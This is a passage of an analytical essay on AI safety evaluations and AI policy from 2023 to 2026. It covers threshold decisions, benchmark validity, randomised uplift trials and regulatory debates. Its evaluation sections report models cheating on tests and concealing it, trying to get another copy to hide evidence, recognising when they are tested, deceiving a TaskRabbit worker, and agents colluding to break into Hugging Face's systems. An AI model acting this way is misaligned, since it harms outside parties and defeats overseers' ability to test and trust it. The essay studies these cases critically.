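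All this assumes that the testers drew out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers discovered that it solved problems much better when prompted to reason in steps. If, under careless testing, half of the dangerous models and 70% of the harmless ones fail the tasks, a model that fails still has a 7% chance of being dangerous, so the test provides very little evidence of safety.

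The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm also weakens as models improve. Once models pass the easy tests, developers must either write harder ones or argue that the model is safe for some other reason, such as effective safeguards.

### "Cannot rule out"

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed its threshold for weapons. Anthropic's policy requires such safeguards if a model has reached a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had been able to rule out earlier models reaching the threshold, but could not do so for Opus 4.

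The rule required Anthropic to show that the model was well below the threshold, so an unclear result counted against the company.

One of the results was unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *Primers • Claude 4* gives average scores of 25% for the internet group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, an uplift (the ratio between the scores) of 2.53. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the limit of acceptable risk and judged that 2.53 was too close to it. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70 and did not need the new safeguards.

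Each average carried an uncertainty of 13 percentage points. If these are margins of error, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12). Those are extreme combinations, but the range is too wide for a score of 2.53 to establish that the true ratio was below 2.8. Anthropic also had other reasons for concern, including reports from some of its outside red-teamers that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

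Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asks whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision about Opus 4. They did under the company's own rule, which requires only doubt about the risk. They give much weaker support to the claim that Opus 4 would help someone make a weapon, which is how newspaper readers may have understood the announcement.

The precautions were also fairly easy to take. The main safeguard was a set of programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They required a moderate amount of computing and wrongly blocked some requests. Anthropic also tightened its defences against theft of the model, and it kept the option of removing the new protections if further study showed they were unnecessary. As with CFCs in spray cans, the burden of proof was easier to accept because losing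 the argument meant only a small change, in this case adding a filter. A company may be less willing to accept that burden when losing means cancelling a product.

In the same decision, Anthropic made the stronger claim that it had ruled out Opus 4 needing the next level of safeguards, ASL-4. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before any model reached ASL-3. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the policy it updated in May 2025 still did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. The company's position is defensible, because ruling out a danger requires defining the danger, not the safeguards against it. But keeping the original promise would have made Anthropic work out its next safeguards before it needed them.

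By this time the word "evaluation" was also coming to cover other practices. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, which describes the model's testing, lists both the trial and expert red-teaming as evaluations. The card for the next version, Claude Opus 4.1, names tests after the conclusion the company hoped to reach, under the heading "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations".

### From "High" to "Critical" at OpenAI

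OpenAI reasoned similarly. As a precaution, it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. It did not have definite evidence that either model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's highest rating is "Critical". On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Less than four weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold. This means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

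A developer can say "cannot rule out" because its tests were too easy or too few, but it needs evidence of what the model can do before it says "meets".

Two days after confirming the rating, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. OpenAI gave the most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers. From then on, the case for release depended on whether the safeguards worked rather than on what the model was unable to do.

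The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports OpenAI's finding that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests that included attempts to bypass its safeguards, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement if the tests were the same, but the absolute figure is less reassuring. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%, chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI monitors accounts, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures.

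According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake customers' legitimate work for misuse, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that in such cases they would stop tasks from software connected directly to the model.

Anthropic has moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, says that the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on regular reports about overall risk. This suits the evidence better, since a score of 2.53 is not very different from one of 2.8. But outsiders will find it harder to say when an overall assessment should have led to a different decision than to ask whether a model had crossed a threshold.

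### Whether safety tests measure safety

All these decisions assume that the tests measure what developers say they measure, a property psychologists call construct validity. Psychologists had to think about it early because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly to check whether a questionnaire measures them accurately.

Ren, Basart and colleagues suspected in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks were measuring a model's general capability. If so, a company could safetywash by training a larger model and presenting its higher score on a "safety" benchmark as progress on safety.

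To test their suspicion, they first reduced capability to a single number. They took the scores of a few dozen language models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination that best separated the models. For the 26 models trained to hold conversations, this number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then ranked the models by this number and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they have no consistent relation, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

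| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people can supervise AI on hard tasks | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving the answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | TAP | −42.8% |
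| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA therefore correlated more closely with the capability ranking than many capability benchmarks did with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with general capability.

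The paper's best example is calibration. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, but that score also rewards correct answers, and across models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure that doesn't reward accuracy had a correlation of only 20.1%. A developer could therefore report better "calibration" just by training a more accurate model.

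A benchmark can be good even if its scores rise with capability. A model that knows more about medicines may give fewer dangerous answers about them, which makes its patients safer. Ren and colleagues accept that a property closely tied to capability will probably improve as models do, and conclude that safety researchers should spend their time on other problems. That is sensible advice about research, but someone deciding whether to release a medical chatbot needs to know whether it is reliable, regardless of whether safety research or more training made it so.

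Their own results show that a strong correlation with capability isn't enough to condemn a test. The biological weapons benchmark correlates with capability about as strongly as QuALITY does, but negatively. They consider it unlikely to mislead anyone, because a company can't make its model look safer on that test by making it more capable. They also say that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too.

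The exact figures warrant some caution. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low, but with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. Developers have also since replaced those models.

### The wider record of AI benchmarks

Careless design is common across language-model benchmarks, not just safety ones. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-life tasks, and 12.3% took their questions entirely from easily obtained data.

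The choice of questions matters. For example, some benchmarks borrow problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its organisers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on these problems is a poor guide to how well it will handle larger numbers.

Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores 71% is better than one that scores 69%. This omission is easy to fix, unlike a contested definition, and fixing it matters more now that companies tie safeguards to particular scores.

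When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Despite this disagreement, the broad pattern is clear, because the 16% figure would still be low even if it were off by a fair amount. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) continues this work by checking, across 56 benchmarks, whether tests meant to measure the same quality agree with one another and differ from tests of other qualities.

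### A score that depends on cheating

METR reports a "time horizon" to make its results easier to interpret. It gives a model more than 100 programming tasks, which take skilled people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

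This let METR use a model's limited abilities as evidence that it posed little risk. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released in late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and cited this to support its conclusion that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. Even the top of that range was less than a working day, and a model that struggles with day-long tasks is unlikely to be able to run a research laboratory.

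In June METR (2026) reported on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with these attempts:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
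| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The middle range extends to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the usual rule put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the most generous rule gave it nearly seven working weeks.

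An employer who wants to know how long a job the model can do properly should count cheating as failure. Someone who fears that a model will get around restrictions has reason to count it as a sign of ability, since finding the hidden answer took skill. But the task was designed to measure a different skill, so neither method gives a sound estimate of how well Sol writes software. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust.

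METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in what models can do. The conclusion is plausible, but it no longer rests on METR's own measurement, and much of the evidence for it came from the model's developer.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's report. METR says it changed no conclusions at their request and that they checked the report for confidential information. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

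### A randomised trial in the laboratory

A benchmark measures what a model can do by itself. The fear about biological weapons, however, is that a model would help someone succeed who otherwise could not. To test this causal claim, researchers need to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and received no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The staff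 who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it:

4/77 = 5.2%

5/76 = 6.6%

5.2% / 6.6% = 0.79

AI users were therefore slightly less likely to succeed, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

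The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With the success rates they got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the trial is weak evidence that no such effect exists.

Other results favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40%, with a range from a 26% reduction to a 162% increase. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had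 registered in advance.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because skills like keeping cells free of contamination are easier to learn by watching someone. This may also explain why a model can outscore experts on written questions about laboratory work and still be of limited use to a beginner in the lab.

The models available to Hong's participants included Claude Opus 4, with its filters for dangerous requests switched off. The result doesn't show that Anthropic was too cautious in May 2025, because Anthropic's trial measured something different. Its participants wrote plans, which Deloitte marked, while Hong's had to grow cells and assemble DNA. Good plans don't guarantee good laboratory work, so a large effect on plans is compatible with a small effect on the work itself. Hong's range also includes a substantial effect, so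 the result doesn't let Anthropic rule out the danger.

Random assignment makes this the most direct evidence about whether AI helps novices, but it applies only to the people, models and amount of training in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. By the time they published in February 2026, developers had released more capable models. A trial that takes eight weeks to run and months to analyse can't keep up with companies that release several models a year, so developers will keep depending on faster but less informative tests.

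### Models that recognise a test

Tests of propensity are also hard to interpret because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed this ability as one to watch for, and compared training a model to pass safety tests with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions only when they detected a test.

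METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation it was in. This weakens any conclusion drawn from good behaviour in tests, because applying it to ordinary use assumes that the model behaves the same way in both. The 3/n limit on failure rates depends on the same assumption, so a thousand clean trials may be weak evidence about a model that recognises all of them as trials. METR's finding doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol hid anything.

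Capability tests also become less reliable if a model has a reason to do badly on purpose. An evaluator who wants to conclude that the model can't do a task then has to show that it was trying.

The model Sol cheated and concealed it, and OpenAI reported worse incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious faults. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection.

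This argument has some merit, but a developer could not be allowed to use it freely. If a company can cite bad behaviour as evidence that its monitoring works and good behaviour as evidence that its model is safe, no result can count against it. METR avoids this problem by not treating good behaviour as sufficient evidence of safety. It argues that tests just before release cannot settle whether a model is safe, and that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems. That need is one reason for later proposals to place outside evaluators inside the companies.

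### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an evaluation caused real damage. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, which are models that can use computers and carry out long tasks by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

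In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Sol had also looked for hidden information about how its tasks would be marked, but this time the information was inside another company.

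The break-in is stronger evidence than most test results. It proves that these agents could attack a real company's systems and would do so without being told to. It doesn't show how often this would happen, and the agents' interest in the scoring program suggests that the evaluation itself gave them a motive that agents doing ordinary work might not have.

Shevlane and colleagues had listed harm during testing as a hazard three years earlier. They gave a mild example from ARC's tests of GPT-4, in which the model wrote deceptive messages that the testers sent to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. They also warned that a badly run test of whether a model could spread by itself might end with the model spreading, and advised evaluators to adopt their own safety rules.

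OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It then tested whether its models would enter forbidden systems when a task was difficult. According to The National CIO Review, the model Astra kept to its assigned task, while Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in public use, tried to reach decoy targets in 56% of comparable tests. Sol's result is easier to believe, since a model has nothing to gain by faking misbehaviour. Astra may have behaved better than Sol or just been better at recognising decoys.

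Before evaluating AI agents' hacking skills, the tester now needs to show that the agents can't escape the test environment, which is harder to show for more capable agents. Hugging Face was harmed when OpenAI's precautions failed, and it had never had the chance to ask how good those precautions were.

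## Policy advocacy and how much evidence a law needs (2023–2026)

Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's precautions. Outsiders usually get a say through legislation, and campaigners had been asking for laws on advanced AI since early 2023. They called their cause "AI safety", the name machine-learning researchers already used for work on problems such as robots knocking over vases. Some of those researchers joined the campaigners.

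### Two appeals in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The institute asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

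According to a copy on Longterm Wiki, the signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. They said developers should use the pause to agree on protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction, and here the developer would have to meet it.

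The letter's signatories wanted a pause regardless of what evaluations found, and there was no test a developer could have passed to end it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how companies might jointly stop work, points out that nobody had linked the calls for a moratorium to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

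No leading company paused. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. It gave no probability of extinction and proposed no policy, so people who wanted to ban the technology could sign alongside people who were building it. The signatures are good evidence that well-informed people took the danger seriously, but they don't show how large it is.

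Campaigners then used the researchers' authority. A flyer from PauseAI, a group that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI work, links to the statement, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell and cites technical papers in footnotes. The papers contain arguments about how training might go wrong, but no measurement of how likely disaster is.

### Who paid

Campaigners and technical researchers often had the same funders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, paid for alignment research and also gave grants to the Center for AI Safety. Politico reported in October 2023 that the foundation was also funding the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a fellowship programme run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Congress was short of people who understood AI,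 but critics feared that these advisers would focus legislators on distant catastrophes and steer them towards rules that suited the leading companies.

The industry had more money. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with over $100 million to spend on electing opponents of strict AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law on advanced models. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

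Companies that say they want AI to be safe disagree about which rules would make it so. In July 2026 supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, published an open letter defending them. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign and published its own position three days later. Anthropic warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Its warnings may be right, but they also suit its business, because it keeps its own models closed and competes with companies that give theirs away.

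### Who wanted to share the name

The first footnote of the pause letter cited the paper on large language models over which Timnit Gebru had left Google. She and her co-authors objected to the letter within days. They thought its focus on imaginary future minds distracted readers from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and copying people's work. Yet they also wanted companies to be responsible for making their tools safe to use.

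Other scholars keep their distance from AI safety because of how its researchers reason. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that they start with a hazard in a model and then work out how it might lead to harm, whereas governments should start with the harm and look for its causes. After nearly 1,400 people died in Hurricane Katrina, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on a new flood control system for New Orleans, but neglected public services had contributed to the deaths along with broken levees. Similarly, a filter on a chatbot's replies may not protect a distressed user, because very long conversations can weaken the model's safety training. The argument works well for harms that depend on people's circumstances, but it is weaker for AI agents that break into another company's systems, because the model is most of the hazard in those cases.

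Civil rights campaigners often object to how AI is used, and no safety test addresses that objection. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Someone who opposes mass surveillance doesn't need to show that the software makes mistakes, and may fear it more if it makes none. The relevant evidence is what the government intends to do and what the law allows.

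Some people with these concerns still worked under the shared name. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Its senior advisers include Alondra Nelson, who had accused the British government of narrowing the word "safety", and John McDermid, one of the engineers whose advice on safety cases Haddon-Cave repeated. But taking part did not guarantee that the report would keep covering their subjects. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only risks from the most capable systems. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered, and leaves these broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations panel.

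### A small chance of a large loss

A scientist who is unsure whether an effect is real can usually wait for another experiment, but a legislator who waits has made a decision, because the existing law stays in force.

Suppose that a rule costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units. If the probability of the loss without the rule is p, the rule prevents an average loss of p × 100. It is worth having if

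p × 100 > 1

p > 1%

In most civil cases the claimant has to show that a claim is "more likely than not", which means a probability above 50%. The threshold is 50% because the court treats a mistake in either side's favour as about equally bad. A legislator could reasonably act on a 2% probability that a rule is needed if failing to pass a needed rule would do 100 times as much harm as passing a needless one.

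This calculation is popular with people who fear catastrophes, and it is correct as far as it goes. Small changes to the example move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | The rule pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The rule prevents only half of the loss | 2% |
| The rule adds a 2% chance of some other loss of 100 | 3% |
| The rule prevents only a tenth of the loss | 10% |
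| A company pays 0.9 of the cost and would suffer 5 of the loss | 18%, for that company |

The case for a rule depends on how much it would lower the probability of disaster, which may be very little even if the danger is great. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what developers and governments do. He is right, so a campaigner has to provide evidence that the rule would reduce the danger as well as evidence that the danger exists.

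The row about a second loss covers most arguments about China. A rule that slowed American companies and left a hostile government with the most powerful AI would also cause a loss, and people who disagree about how likely that is will disagree about the rule.

The last row shows why a company may sincerely ask for stronger evidence than the public needs. The company would pay nearly all the cost of the rule, but other people would suffer most of the loss.

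The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows p, the annual probability of a catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, showing from the record alone that it is below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout. Expert opinion doesn't settle it either. If half the experts say 0.1% and half say 10%, the average is about 5%, well above the threshold, yet half of them think the rule is a waste of money. Campaigners can also lower the threshold by naming a bigger loss. If the loss is a million times the cost of the rule, a one-in-a-million chance is enough, and almost any rule would pass.

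### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature considered SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to address such a risk. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and keep the ability to shut down models they controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

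The standard of proof changed as the bill moved through the legislature. An early version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. After companies objected, Wiener replaced this with "reasonable care", which a developer can show by taking sensible precautions, even if something then goes wrong.

The technology industry still lobbied hard against the bill. According to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), the State Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15. Musk supported it, and Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, criticised it. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024), found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous".

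Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a reason to extend the bill rather than reject it. Wiener had set the threshold high to spare small companies, and a law without a threshold would have met more opposition.

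Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a system, applying strict standards to a large model doing something trivial and none to a small one making important decisions. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, answers that a law about uses can't be enforced on people who misuse a model, so developers have to take precautions while building it. Newsom's objection is sound for software that screens job applicants, where the danger depends on the employer's decisions. Mowshowitz has the better argument about a model that can help attack a power grid, since attackers won't tell a regulator how they plan to use it.

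Newsom's last objection was that any Californian law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", though he also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not say what evidence short of a catastrophe would be enough. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to do the things the bill was meant to prevent, so it was "not science fiction at all". Those attempts do not show that AI models could give criminals much help.

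Newsom asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to analyse the risks. In September 2025, after the group delivered its report, he signed another of Wiener's bills. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but omits most of what companies had disliked about SB 1047.

### Measuring what AI adds

Opponents of SB 1047 often said that nobody had measured the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had set out how to assess this for open-weight models. Researchers should:

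1. Say who would misuse the model, and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without it.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what the model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could strengthen their defences.
6. State their assumptions and what they don't know.

A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little risk if Wikipedia explains it too. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different dangers and found that six had not completed every step of the method. Applying it themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models as well. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let someone without skill use a phone to make pictures of a particular person, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands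 of people have downloaded.

These findings concern the open models of early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risks to change as models improved. They also noted that the method doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of or weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and they did not consider takeover by AI.

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a growing risk. If ten successive models each raise a risk by 10%, every release looks harmless, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times as large. Someone therefore has to keep comparing new models with a fixed starting point.

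Kapoor and colleagues wrote their framework mainly for researchers and cautioned that an incomplete study wasn't necessarily wrong. Later that year, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz made a much stronger demand, arguing that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. This standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new law, so if nobody does the studies, companies avoid new regulation.

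### The argument about evidence-based policy

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collected Casado's demand and similar ones. It quotes Newsom's veto and a letter in which members of Congress said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. It also quotes Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at Stanford, who thought there was no massive evidence of discrimination by AI. The same objection was therefore raised to fears of catastrophe and of discrimination.

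Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies decide what to disclose. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many of them work for companies that a law would affect. A good safety record can also mislead people, as the Nimrod's did. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

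They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and oil companies. They print quotations about tobacco, climate change and AI side by side, with the subjects removed, and invite readers to guess which is which. The exercise is clever but proves little, because people also ask for more evidence when they do need it. With the subject removed, the biologists' fears about combining DNA in 1974 would have looked similar. They make a better argument against *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others who wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopted far-reaching rules. Five of the 17, including a vice-president of Meta, had ties to technology companies that the article did not disclose. Legislators needed to know about these ties, even though they don't make the article wrong.

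Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by making them register a model, report incidents or pay for an outside assessment. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, from whistleblower protection to reports on the use of computing power. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States only one, the creation of a government institute.

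This is a good answer to Casado, but Casper and colleagues are too confident that process rules will produce useful information. New York's audit law is a process rule, and researchers found few published audits under it. British officials had a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, but it missed the design flaws that led to a fatal crash in 2006. Casper and colleagues want courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. That would discourage empty paperwork, but no country they examined had adopted it.

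The two sides have since moved closer. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group, this time listing their business interests, recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also wanted governments to decide in advance how to respond if particular evidence appeared, so that people who disagree about whether it will appear can still agree on the response. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence should justify a binding limit on what a company may build.

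In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, society may suffer serious harm first. The report does not recommend any policy, but it finds that reliable safety testing has become harder because more models can now tell a test from real use. This weakens the case for waiting, which usually depends on the expectation that better evidence will come later.

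### AI companies' employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The named signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

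They worried that AI systems would begin designing their successors faster than people could understand or control the results. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole industry, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

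This was a much smaller request than the one in the 2023 letter, and it needs less evidence. Developing a way to check that a rival has stopped training is a far smaller burden than stopping, so it could be worthwhile even if the danger is improbable. But the signatories didn't say what evidence should trigger a slowdown, and without a trigger the companies could argue about whether to slow down until it was too late. OpenAI as a company endorsed the effort in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said it expected the world would need to slow AI development "at some point in the future".

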